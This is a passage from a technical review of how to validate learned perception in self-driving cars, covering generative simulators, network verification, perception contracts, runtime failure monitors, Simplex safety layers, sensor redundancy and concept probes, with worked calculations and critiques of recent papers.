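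Vista's video was slightly more realistic, but Epona followed commands better. Neither would have been adequate to replay the Tempe crash, in which 5.6 seconds passed between first detection and impact.

NVIDIA reports more encouraging results for a newer generative simulator in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). Four driving models drove 501 scenes of 20 seconds each, once in this simulator and once in reconstructions of the same scenes. The models' ranking by collisions and road departures was the same in both. NVIDIA calls this direct evidence that the simulator is a faithful proxy for the real world.

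That claim seems too strong. The comparison was with another simulator, and it counted incidents only while the car was within 4 m of its recorded path. Three of the four driving models were the same model with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. A correct ranking also doesn't provide a failure rate. However, video from the reconstructions deteriorated quickly as cars moved away from the recorded path, while the generated video stayed much more realistic. Closed-loop tests need video that stays realistic away from that path, though realistic video can still show the wrong response to the car's actions.

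Waymo (2026) introduced a world model in February that generates both camera and lidar data, including scenes with a tornado or an elephant on the road. The announcement doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality, and Waymo has no recordings of its own to compare with simulated events that its fleet has never observed. Waymo builds its driving software, its simulator and the system that grades the driving from one foundation model, so all three could share the same blind spots. If that model misrepresents an unusual vehicle, the simulator might draw the vehicle wrongly, the driving software might respond to the wrong version, and the grading system might rate that response as acceptable.

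A search can show that developers looked hard for failures within a defined range of scenes, and either fixed them or estimated their frequency. This evidence is invalid if the network makes different errors on simulated data than on real data, and it doesn't cover hazards outside the chosen range. For example, an algorithm that varied only walking speed and fog would never have generated a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, as in the Tempe crash.

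### Proving properties of a network

A proof covers every case in a set, including cases nobody thought to test. Neural-network verification starts with a precise statement, such as "if no pixel in this image changes by more than 1%, the confidence for the pedestrian stays above 0.5".

The simplest method calculates with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1, and that range becomes an input to the next layer. If the lower limit of the final confidence is above 0.5, the statement holds for every image in the set.

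These ranges are often too wide. For example, if two units both output a, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. But range arithmetic treats the two values as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this extra width can grow until the final range is useless for a proof.

An exact method avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Where the sign of a unit's input is uncertain, the software examines both possibilities, so 50 uncertain units can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. Modern tools handle larger networks by calculating tighter ranges and splitting only where necessary. In the worst case, the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of these units, and a camera detector may have millions of them.

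Besides being hard to scale, network verification is limited because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. A proof about one image and its near copies doesn't cover the same pedestrian in fog or in a wheelchair. In a safety case, verification can therefore support only narrow claims, such as that slight sensor noise won't change the output for certain images. The proof behind such a claim doesn't apply if real noise exceeds the assumed 1%.

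### Perception contracts

It may be easier to work out how much error the rest of the car can tolerate. A perception contract specifies, for each true state of the car, which perception outputs are acceptable. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, set out two conditions for it:

- Conformance: in every safe state, and in all the weather and light the contract covers, the actual perception output is one of the acceptable ones.
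- Correctness: from every safe state, any acceptable output leads the controller to an action that keeps the car in a safe state.

If the car starts in a safe state and both conditions hold, it can never leave the safe states.

Take a car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.6 m wide. It stays in the lane as long as its centre is no more than 0.9 m from the middle. Let d be its true offset and e the error in the perception system's measurement of it. At each step, the controller steers to remove half of the measured offset, while wind and bends push the car sideways by an amount w of up to 0.1 m. The new offset is then:

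d − ½(d + e) + w = ½d − ½e + w

The worst case is a car already at the edge of the safe range, where d is 0.9 m and the error and the wind both push it outwards. To stay in the lane, it needs

0.45 + ½|e| + 0.1 ≤ 0.9, which means |e| ≤ 0.7 m.

If the error never exceeds 0.7 m, this car stays in its lane whatever causes the error. With an error of 1 m, the offset could reach 1.05 m and the car could cross the line. A car in the middle of the lane has more room, so the contract can allow an error of up to 1.6 m there. The general limit is |e| ≤ 1.6 − |d|.

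Real versions also include the car's heading and speed. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes a lane-keeping system in which a network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in a camera image. Software then estimates the car's offset and heading from the markings and passes both to a standard steering controller.

Engineers can prove the correctness condition with established methods because it involves only the controller and the motion of the car, but developers can only test conformance on data because it involves the network. After 3,000 independent measurements without a violation, the rate of violations could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three, or one every 100 seconds at ten measurements a second.

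The main benefit for a safety case is that developers can replace a vague requirement, such as "lane detection must be good enough", with a number they can test against. The guarantee no longer holds if perception violates the contract, if the weather is outside the range the guarantee covers, or if the model of the car's motion is wrong, as it may be on ice.

### Correcting perception with a contract

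A contract starts from the car's true state, which the car doesn't know while driving. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse, estimating all the states that could have produced each perception output. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these were true. If the system measures 30 m to the car ahead and the real distance could be anywhere from 22 to 33 m, the controller acts as if the distance were 22 m.

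To learn these ranges, they collected about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs during three hours of driving in CARLA in 20 kinds of weather. They trained a Bayesian neural network on the pairs. Its parameters are random, so repeated runs on the same input give a spread of answers.

They then tested the method on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With LaneNet and a YOLO detector, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios but left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the time to finish them by an average of 2.8%.

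Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 failures to broken conformance, meaning that the true state was outside the estimated range. The proof requires the range to always contain the true state, but on separate test data it did so 91.2% of the time. The correction's success also depended heavily on the controller. It made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with the simplest steering controller but only 6 of 15 with another.

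The proof also assumes that an action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the others. This is reasonable for braking, since a car that slows enough for a vehicle 22 m away will also be safe if that vehicle is 33 m away. It is doubtful for steering, because a correction that keeps a car at the left edge in its lane could push a car at the right edge out of it. The estimated ranges come from simulated rain and fog, so developers would have to collect new data in real weather, with accurate measurements of the car's position, before using the method on a road.

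## Monitors and independent safety checks on the vehicle

While the car is driving, a runtime monitor checks whether the planner can rely on the perception output. If it raises an alarm, the car can slow down, pull over or hand control to a person. A safety layer goes further by detecting obstacles itself and braking if the main software does not respond to one. Either can be the basis for the safety guarantee only if it catches the dangerous errors without stopping the car for harmless ones.

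### Confidence and calibration

A detector already attaches a confidence score to every box, so the simplest monitor raises an alarm when scores are low. This works only if the scores are realistic. Of 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, about 900 should match real objects. If only 750 do, the detector is overconfident, and developers can calibrate it without changing the network by adding a step that converts 0.9 to 0.75. However, this correction comes from a particular set of recordings and may be wrong in weather that those recordings lack.

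Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman describe another approach in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. Developers train several networks on the same task, or run one network several times with some randomness inside it, and compare the outputs. If five networks give a possible pedestrian scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.62, and the wide spread is a warning that the detection may be unreliable.

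Neither method helps much with the most dangerous error, missing a pedestrian completely, because there may be no box and therefore no score to calibrate. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a simple confidence monitor on a lidar detector and found that it did worse than chance at picking out frames with a missed object. They suggest this is probably because crowded frames contain more objects to miss, but also more objects that the detector finds with high confidence.

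### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. One method stores the network's internal activations for many training images. The monitor then measures how far each new image's activations are from the nearest stored ones, and raises an alarm if the distance is large. For example, an image of an electric scooter might have triggered an alarm when scooters were new.

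But a detector can work well in an unfamiliar scene and miss people in a familiar one. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether three methods that flag unfamiliar images could identify those in which YOLOv8, a common camera detector, had missed a person. The methods were scored by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen image with an error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen image without one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. On everyday photographs similar to the training data, the three methods scored between 0.53 and 0.54. On cartoons, sketches and other unusual images, two of them scored higher, at 0.66 and 0.69, because unfamiliarity and failure occur together more often in such images.

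### Predicting missed objects

A more direct method is to train the monitor on the detector's mistakes. Developers run the detector on labelled data, mark each frame in which it missed something, and train a second, smaller network to recognise such frames from the detector's internal activations.

Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor also uses DINO, a large general-purpose vision network. It compares DINO's representation of the image with the detector's and flags a mismatch as a possible error. On familiar images it reached an AUROC of 0.93. With the threshold set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images.

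That is a large gain, but the monitor only sets aside images that probably contain missed people, without locating them, and a car would still have to do something safe each time. The gain is smaller on unfamiliar data. In images with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, and across six unusual kinds of image it rose from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and novel images, which its results contradict.

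Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, tested a similar idea on road scenes. Their monitor reads four layers of a camera detector and learns how much weight to give each. On the KITTI dataset its AUROC was 0.91 with one detector and 0.84 with another. On BDD100K, which is larger and has more varied weather and light, the figures fell to 0.80 and 0.72. In the 0.72 case, the monitor missed only 3% of the frames with errors, but it did so by raising many alarms, and the published scores imply that about 31% of them were false.

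TRIM gives the clearest account of this trade-off. It monitors CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on nuScenes, and counts an error when the detector misses any road user in a corridor 11 m wide and 50 m long ahead of the car. For each frame, software summarises the detector's activations with simple statistics, such as the mean and maximum of each channel. A small network then looks at the last four summaries, which cover 1.5 seconds. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.704, up from 0.686 for a single frame. Developers can set the alarm threshold wherever they like, with these results:

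| Frames with a missed object that trigger an alarm | Frames without one that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | at least 92% |

The detector missed something in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. At the 95% setting, the monitor would raise an alarm on about 4,700 frames, and four out of five alarms would be false. Even at the 50% setting, a car processing two frames per second with perception working perfectly would get a false alarm about every two seconds on average. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend TRIM as a lightweight extra signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

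Some of these alarms concern errors that wouldn't matter. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) estimated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each perception error. On nuScenes and a second dataset, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's chosen thresholds. A monitor trained only on the remaining errors might raise fewer alarms, but it would have fewer examples to learn from.

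### The fuzzy-rule monitor

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor meant to give reasons people can read. The monitor learns fuzzy rules, which link a loosely defined group of conditions to an outcome. The conditions include weather, street type, time of day, and image brightness and contrast. The method found ten groups using BDD100K images and the errors of a YOLOv5 detector, and it marked two as unreliable. One of the two was a clear night on a city street with a dark, low-contrast image.

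Rules like this are useful for writing an operational design domain. Salvi and colleagues turned the ten groups into a specification that excludes the two unreliable ones, and 87% of their validation images fell within it. They then tested the rules as a runtime monitor on those images, alongside several standard classifiers. For the misses they considered hazardous, meaning a car missed in the area directly ahead, the published rates work out as follows:

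| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | False alarms, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms because it raised few alarms at all. It caught none of the hazardous misses, but the images contained only about a dozen, so this 0% rate is imprecise. Misses of all kinds were far more common, and it caught only about 4% of them.

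Salvi and colleagues claim in the abstract that the monitor increased safety more than existing ones while keeping the system available, but their results support only the part about availability. They argue that there was little safety left to gain because they had already excluded the unreliable conditions. That is hard to accept when the detector still missed something in about 40% of the remaining images. A more basic explanation is that the monitor's inputs describe the conditions and not the objects in the scene. It can learn that dark streets are risky, but it can't distinguish between two equally dark images if the detector missed a car in only one of them.

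### Comparing one sensor with another

A monitor can also compare perception channels that use different sensors. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that calculates a zone around the car from its speed and steering angle, then checks that a camera network and a lidar network find the same objects in that zone, within set tolerances. A laboratory test on a model car showed that the software runs but gave no error rates.

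A later version, *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), compares several networks and passes an object on only if a majority confirm it. This should remove many false detections, but if only one of three networks detects a real pedestrian, the vote also removes that pedestrian from the fused picture. The system does raise a safety flag when the networks disagree seriously, so a cautious planner could still slow the vehicle.

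If every channel misses the pedestrian, there is no disagreement to detect. In the NIST drive at 25 mph, for example, all five detectors missed the same stop sign. The survey by Yatbaz and colleagues notes that looking for inconsistencies assumes that enough of the outputs are correct.

### Simplex: a simple layer that can overrule a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in 2001. A controller too complex to verify drives the vehicle, and a simpler one that engineers can verify takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state. This design tolerates faults in the complex controller as long as the switch and the simple controller work.

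Perception Simplex, from a group that includes Sha, applies the idea to obstacle detection. Its safety layer uses a classical algorithm, not a neural network, to group lidar points into clusters. Geometry gives the conditions under which the algorithm must find an obstacle. At distance x, it is guaranteed to find any obstacle at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm.

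Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m. An obstacle 0.5 m tall is guaranteed to be found within 30 m, which is enough distance for a car to stop from 30 mph on dry asphalt but not on wet. A box 0.3 m tall is guaranteed to be found only within 10 m, which is too close for the car to stop from that speed. The guarantee is therefore useful only for obstacles above a minimum size and cars below a maximum speed.

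The layer checks only whether something is there, so it doesn't need a definition of what a pedestrian looks like. This avoids much of the specification problem but makes the layer very conservative. It treats everything in view as if it were in the car's path, and its only response is to stop the car completely.

### What Synergistic Simplex changes

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce these stops by letting the two layers exchange information. When the safety layer finds an obstacle that the learned software has ignored, it first sends the obstacle's position to the planner and requests a new path. If the new path passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise the safety layer brakes.

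The safety layer also receives information from the learned software, which safety standards normally forbid. It uses the software's lane markings to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away.

They tested the lane link in CARLA with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's actions on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present. Each design drove ten times in each situation:

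| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 collisions | 10 routes completed |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, always stopped | 1 route completed |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | No collisions, always stopped | 7 routes completed |

No design hit the obstacle in the next lane. Because TransFuser++ cannot accept outside constraints, Bansal and colleagues tested the link to the planner separately in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car got past the obstacle and completed 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested both links in one vehicle. The CARLA runs also took place in clear daylight, with no traffic and only one kind of fault. They show that the mechanism works as designed, but they provide little evidence of how often it would help on real roads.

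The guarantee is that if a missed obstacle is the only fault, the car won't hit it. This requires that:

- all obstacles stand still, or move away from the car
- every sensor works correctly
- the car stays below the speed that the lidar geometry allows
- lane detection and the brakes work.

The first condition excludes anyone crossing the road, so the guarantee would not have covered the Tempe crash. Bansal and colleagues consider motorways with separated traffic a more suitable setting and describe crossing road users as an open problem.

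They argue that assuming correct lane detection, like assuming working brakes, adds little because every car needs both anyway. The comparison is weak because lane detection is itself a learned function, and bad weather can make learned perception unsafe, as in Miao and colleagues' simulations.

The paper's own formulas show what the change costs when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error alone leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The risk is then

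- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer.

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal and stress that neither design guarantees anything in this case. But if f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the three risks are 10%, 51% and 91%. Whether this matters depends on how often both functions fail at once. The paper treats them as independent because neither uses the other's output, but they work from the same sensor data, so glare or heavy rain could affect both.

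### Waymo's validation layer

According to Waymo's August 2026 post, the company's AI-based validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this design "non-negotiable" for driving at scale without a human.

Unlike the safety layer in a Simplex design, Waymo's layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. It can probably assess complicated situations that a lidar clustering algorithm could not, but engineers have to validate it by testing, as they do the driving software. The post doesn't report how often the layer intervenes, how often it is wrong, or what it misses.

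Waymo also doesn't explain where the layer gets its information about the road. If the layer uses the same list of objects as the planner, it will approve a path through an undetected pedestrian, because the path won't appear to break any physical limit or traffic law. The layer would then be good at catching planning errors but would catch almost no perception errors. A layer with its own detector could catch some of these misses, but it might miss the same unusual pedestrian if developers trained that detector on the same recordings or built it from the same foundation model. Calling the layer independent means little until Waymo says whether it shares an object list, training recordings or a foundation model with the driver.

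The system as a whole still lets some bad paths through. On 20 November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people direct the traffic. The recalls came days after California barred the cars from its freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One of the incidents behind the ban involved a car that tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Neither report mentions the validation layer. It may have misinterpreted the situation in the same way as the driving software, or its rules may not have covered it.

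### How much two channels are worth

The case for a second channel is usually a multiplication. If two channels each miss one object in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in 100 million cases:

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as dense fog, that affects both. The joint rate is

0.01 × 0.0001 + (0.99 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.00000101

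or about one in a million, a hundred times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the first term:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss the object |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | about 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | about 1 in 100,000 |

Common causes also reduce the benefit of better channels. If engineers cut each channel's failure rate tenfold, the rate at which both fail together would fall a hundredfold if the failures were independent, but only about tenfold if 1% of failures have a common cause.

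*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) treats the same problem in terms of correlation. For two channels with miss rate p and correlation ρ, the joint miss rate is p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is one in 10,000, a correlation of 0.01 again gives a joint rate of about one in a million. That is about 100 times the rate for independent channels, though most statisticians would call a correlation of 0.01 negligible.

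*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) distinguishes overlapping sensors, whose data one system combines, from separate channels that can each drive the car alone. It multiplies failure rates only for the separate channels. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from Mobileye, proposes three subsystems built on different technologies, with a majority vote. It assumes that any two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. If each subsystem fails with probability p, the vote fails with probability at most 3cp². When p is one in 10,000, this bound is 3 in 100 million if c is 1, and 3 in a million if c is 100, which corresponds to 1% of failures having a common cause.

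Developers therefore need to measure c, the fraction of one channel's misses that the other shares, and this takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, 30,000 objects without a miss would show that one channel misses fewer than one in 10,000. To show that fewer than 1% of its misses are shared, developers would need about 300 misses by that channel, all of them caught by the other. At one miss per 10,000 objects, collecting those misses would take about three million objects. Redundancy therefore doesn't remove the need for large tests, unless engineers can show in some other way that the channels' misses have no common causes. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that developers either verify independence or include the dependence in their statistical model.

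### What is known about shared failures

Cameras, lidar and radar work on different physical principles, so their failures are often likely to be separate. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026), a review of research on sensor faults, identifies several causes that involve more than one type of sensor. Rain, snow and fog scatter light, which degrades both cameras and lidar. Heat can shift the calibration of lidar and radar. Vibration can move sensors out of alignment with one another, and a timing error can make correct measurements from two sensors disagree.

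Possenti and colleagues treat interacting faults as a separate category and note that earlier work covers them only marginally. They also released software that injects 94 kinds of fault into camera, lidar and radar recordings. Researchers can use it to test how perception performs when two sensors degrade together, but not to measure how often this happens on the road. The review lists causes and symptoms but gives no rates for joint failures.

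Different sensors also don't protect against shared gaps in the training data. If annotators left electric scooter riders unlabelled, a camera network and a lidar network may both learn to ignore them. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measures that assess groups of detectors object by object, which is where such shared misses would show up.

A large robotaxi fleet passes enough pedestrians and vehicles to collect the necessary data quickly, but joint misses are hard to find. Software can search the log for cases where one channel detected a pedestrian and the other didn't. When both channels miss the pedestrian, the log shows no disagreement, so someone has to label the raw recordings to find the miss.

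## Readable intermediate outputs and checks on learned concepts

A detector that fails to report a pedestrian may still have responded to a head or a leg in one of its layers. Engineers who can read these intermediate results can look for missed detections in unlabelled recordings. To make the results readable, they can design the network to output objects and other defined quantities at intermediate stages, or attach small models to a finished network and train them to detect human concepts in its activations.

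### Waymo's objects and embeddings

A structured representation is an intermediate output with a defined meaning, such as the object list that the planner uses in the classical design. Waymo's model also produces an object list, but the path it plans doesn't depend on that list alone. In December 2025, Waymo called learned embeddings the "rich interface" between the model's components. Structured outputs, such as objects and road elements, supplement these embeddings.

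Waymo uses the structured outputs for safety checks on the road, to run large simulations efficiently and to grade driving during training. Its World Decoder takes in outputs from the sensor-fusion and vision-language components, including embeddings, then predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Information in the embeddings can therefore affect the path without appearing in any readable output.

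Suppose a pedestrian is about to step into the road, and a check compares the planned path with the object list:

| Pedestrian in the object list? | Pedestrian in the embeddings? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The car yields, and the list shows a reason |
| Yes | No | The car may fail to yield, but the check can reject its path |
| No | Yes | The car may yield for a reason nobody can read |
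| No | No | The car may fail to yield, and the check approves its path |

The list is useful as a check even if the planner ignores it. But one encoder produces both the list and the embeddings, so a pedestrian missing from one is probably often missing from the other. Waymo has not published how often the two disagree. The World Decoder also produces signals for validating paths, so Waymo's validation layer may rely partly on the component whose paths it checks.

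Engineers could close the bypass by giving the planner only the list, but Hawke and colleagues' objection would then apply, because the planner would lose everything that the chosen classes and attributes leave out. Even a readable layer can carry hidden information, which is called concept leakage. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in concept bottleneck models, where each unit in one layer represents a named concept. Because training rewards accuracy, these units may learn to encode other information too. For example, a "pedestrian" score might be 0.91 for people on marked crossings and 0.93 for everyone else. An engineer would read both as confident detections, but later layers could use the difference to tell whether the person is on a marked crossing.

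### How to train a concept probe

A concept probe is a small model that detects a human concept in a network's internal activations. The network's own parameters stay fixed, so engineers can add probes to a detector that is already trained. For the concept "head", they would:

1. Mark the heads in a set of images.
2. Run the images through the detector and save the activations of one layer. For each position in the image, the layer typically outputs a few hundred numbers, one per channel.
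3. Find a weight for each channel that makes the weighted sum high on heads and low elsewhere.
4. Test the probe on images that they did not use for fitting.

Suppose a layer has three channels, with activations of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 at some position. If the probe's weights are 1.5, −1.0 and 0.5 and its constant term is −1.0, the sum is 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 2.0. A standard function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 turns this into 0.88, which indicates a probable head.

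Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, fitted such probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, two detectors trained on everyday photographs. The probes located these body parts only roughly on held-out images, even with the best threshold for each probe. The overlap between predicted and labelled areas (IoU) ranged from 0.44 for eyes in Mask R-CNN to 0.14 for ankles in EfficientDet.

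A probe is also weak evidence if refitting it gives a different answer. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) fitted each probe 15 times from different starting points, on three detectors and three image classifiers. Their stability score multiplies the F1 score by the average similarity between the weight vectors from different runs. The F1 score combines precision and recall to measure how well the probe separates its concept from others. The average similarity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction.

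Probes with one weight for every activation in a layer were fairly unstable. In one YOLOv5 layer, they had an F1 of 0.87, but the similarity between runs was only 0.62, which gives a stability of 0.54. Averaging each channel over the whole image first raised similarity to 0.96 and stability to 0.92. The best stability scores for the other two detectors, 0.88 and 0.91, also came with averaging. However, after averaging, the probe no longer shows where in the image the concept is. About 60 training images per concept were enough in most cases.

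That is a small labelling effort, but the test images were easier than street scenes. For the detectors, the researchers pasted image patches of heads, torsos and legs onto random noise. They had chosen these patches from patterns that an automatic method found in YOLOv5's layers, so at least this detector already represented the concepts clearly.

A single weight vector may also be too simple to represent a concept. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) fitted a separate vector for each image and examined how the vectors clustered. In some networks, nearby and distant cars formed separate groups, while the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. A probe that averages over all examples can hide a small group. If most of the labelled heads are close to the camera, for instance, the probe can score well on average even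 if it fails on heads 60 m away.

Most of this research uses single camera images. Lee and colleagues found very little work on video or on combinations of sensors, although a car may need motion to tell a real pedestrian from a picture of a person on the side of a truck.

### Turning a rule into an alarm

Probes let engineers check rules about concepts the detector doesn't report, such as the rule that a visible body part belongs to a person. If a probe finds a leg where the detector reports no person, either the detector has missed someone or the probe is wrong.

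Schwalbe and colleagues express the rule in fuzzy logic, where a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Let a be the probe's score for a body part at some pixel, and b the detector's score for a person there. In one version of fuzzy logic, the truth of "if body part, then person" is 1 − a + ab. The alarm score is one minus this value:

alarm = a × (1 − b)

| Leg score (a) | Person score (b) | Alarm score |
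|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

When there are several probes, the software first combines their scores. An arm score of 0.5 and a leg score of 0.6 give a body-part score of 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. To judge a whole image, the software averages the alarm scores within windows of 33 by 33 pixels and takes the highest average, which prevents a single noisy pixel from triggering an alarm. Each window is about as tall as a typical head in the test images. None of these steps requires a label for the person, so engineers could run the check on unlabelled recordings from a fleet.

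The alarm score distinguished pixels in missed parts of people from all other pixels with an AUROC of 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.85 for EfficientDet. The AUROC fell to 0.63 and 0.70 when the score was used to identify whole images in which the detector had missed a sizeable part of a person. Fuzzy logic helped only slightly, since a version with true-or-false values scored 0.62 and 0.68.

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of detection errors. As a general alarm, however, it was barely better than flagging every image. Mask R-CNN made such an error in about 28% of the test images, so flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.43. The monitor's best F1 was 0.47. They also report that the monitor for EfficientDet could catch at least 98% of the faulty images with a precision of at least 60%. But the published scores suggest that nearly 60% of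 the images were faulty, so flagging every image would have had almost the same precision.

The rule was more useful for picking out a few images to study. With a strict threshold for EfficientDet, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but the monitor caught only about a tenth of the faulty images. In the images with the lowest rule scores, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets, and sometimes drew boxes that were too small around partly hidden people. This internal analysis pointed to specific weaknesses, and an engineer could respond by adding such images to the training data. However, the researchers didn't count how often each error occurred or test whether new training data fixed it.

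They also tried the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, to find false detections. For Mask R-CNN, the AUROC was 0.93. But only 1.6% of its detections were false by the study's definition, so correct detections still caused most of the alarms, and the best F1 was 0.25.

Schwalbe and colleagues warn that the rules' assumptions about anatomy could lead to unequal safety guarantees. For example, if the probes detect only uncovered arms and legs, the alarm will work less well for someone in a long coat or with a blanket over their knees.

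### Searching for inputs that break a rule

A rule can also guide a search for failures. In an adversarial attack, software looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a network give a wrong answer. An attack on an image of a stop sign may succeed by disrupting the network's response to red, which reveals little about how the network combines colour and shape.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose attacking a rule rather than the network's output. For example, to attack the rule "if something is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", the search must find an image in which the probes still detect red and octagonal but the network no longer detects a stop sign. A successful attack on another rule, "if something isn't octagonal, it isn't a stop sign", could leave the final answer correct while the octagon probe no longer responds, an inconsistency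 that an ordinary attack on the output is not designed to find.

The paper proves that ordinary attacks are a special case of this method, and that adding conditions to an attack never enlarges the set of outputs that count as a success and usually shrinks it. The expected benefits are a more efficient search and more useful examples for retraining. The proof doesn't establish either, because a smaller set of successful outputs can also be harder to reach. The paper describes planned experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and general photographs but reports no results.

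An attack may also fool a probe instead of exposing a fault in the network. In the stop-sign example, the altered sign might no longer look red to a person, while the probe still detects red. Dankworth and Schwalbe note that retraining may change the activations so much that the attached probes stop working. Developers would then have to refit and retest the probes for each new version, or keep the earlier layers fixed, which would prevent those layers from improving.

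### Does the network use what the probe finds?

The main objection to probes is that they can find a concept the network doesn't use. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, treats a probe's accuracy as a measure of how well a layer encodes information about a concept, but that information may have no effect on the output. For example, a pedestrian detector might rely on the painted stripes of crossings even though a probe can detect heads from its activations. A developer who cited that probe as proof that the detector recognises people by their bodies would be wrong.

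This objection matters much less for an alarm. The body-part rule raises an alarm precisely when a leg is present in the activations but has not led to a detection. The alarm is useful as long as such cases often coincide with missed people, which engineers can measure. The objection is serious when a safety case uses probes to explain why the detector works.

One response is to use a simple probe, such as a weighted sum. A large probe could learn to recognise heads from raw visual detail, even if the detector had never learned the concept. A weighted sum is much less able to do this, but it can still pick up information that the detector ignores.

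A better reply is to measure whether the output depends on the concept. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and engineers can calculate how the pedestrian score changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. Take a layer with two channels, in which the direction for "head" is (0.6, 0.8). If the pedestrian score rises by 0.5 per unit of the first channel and by 0.1 per unit of the second, its sensitivity to "head" is

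0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.38

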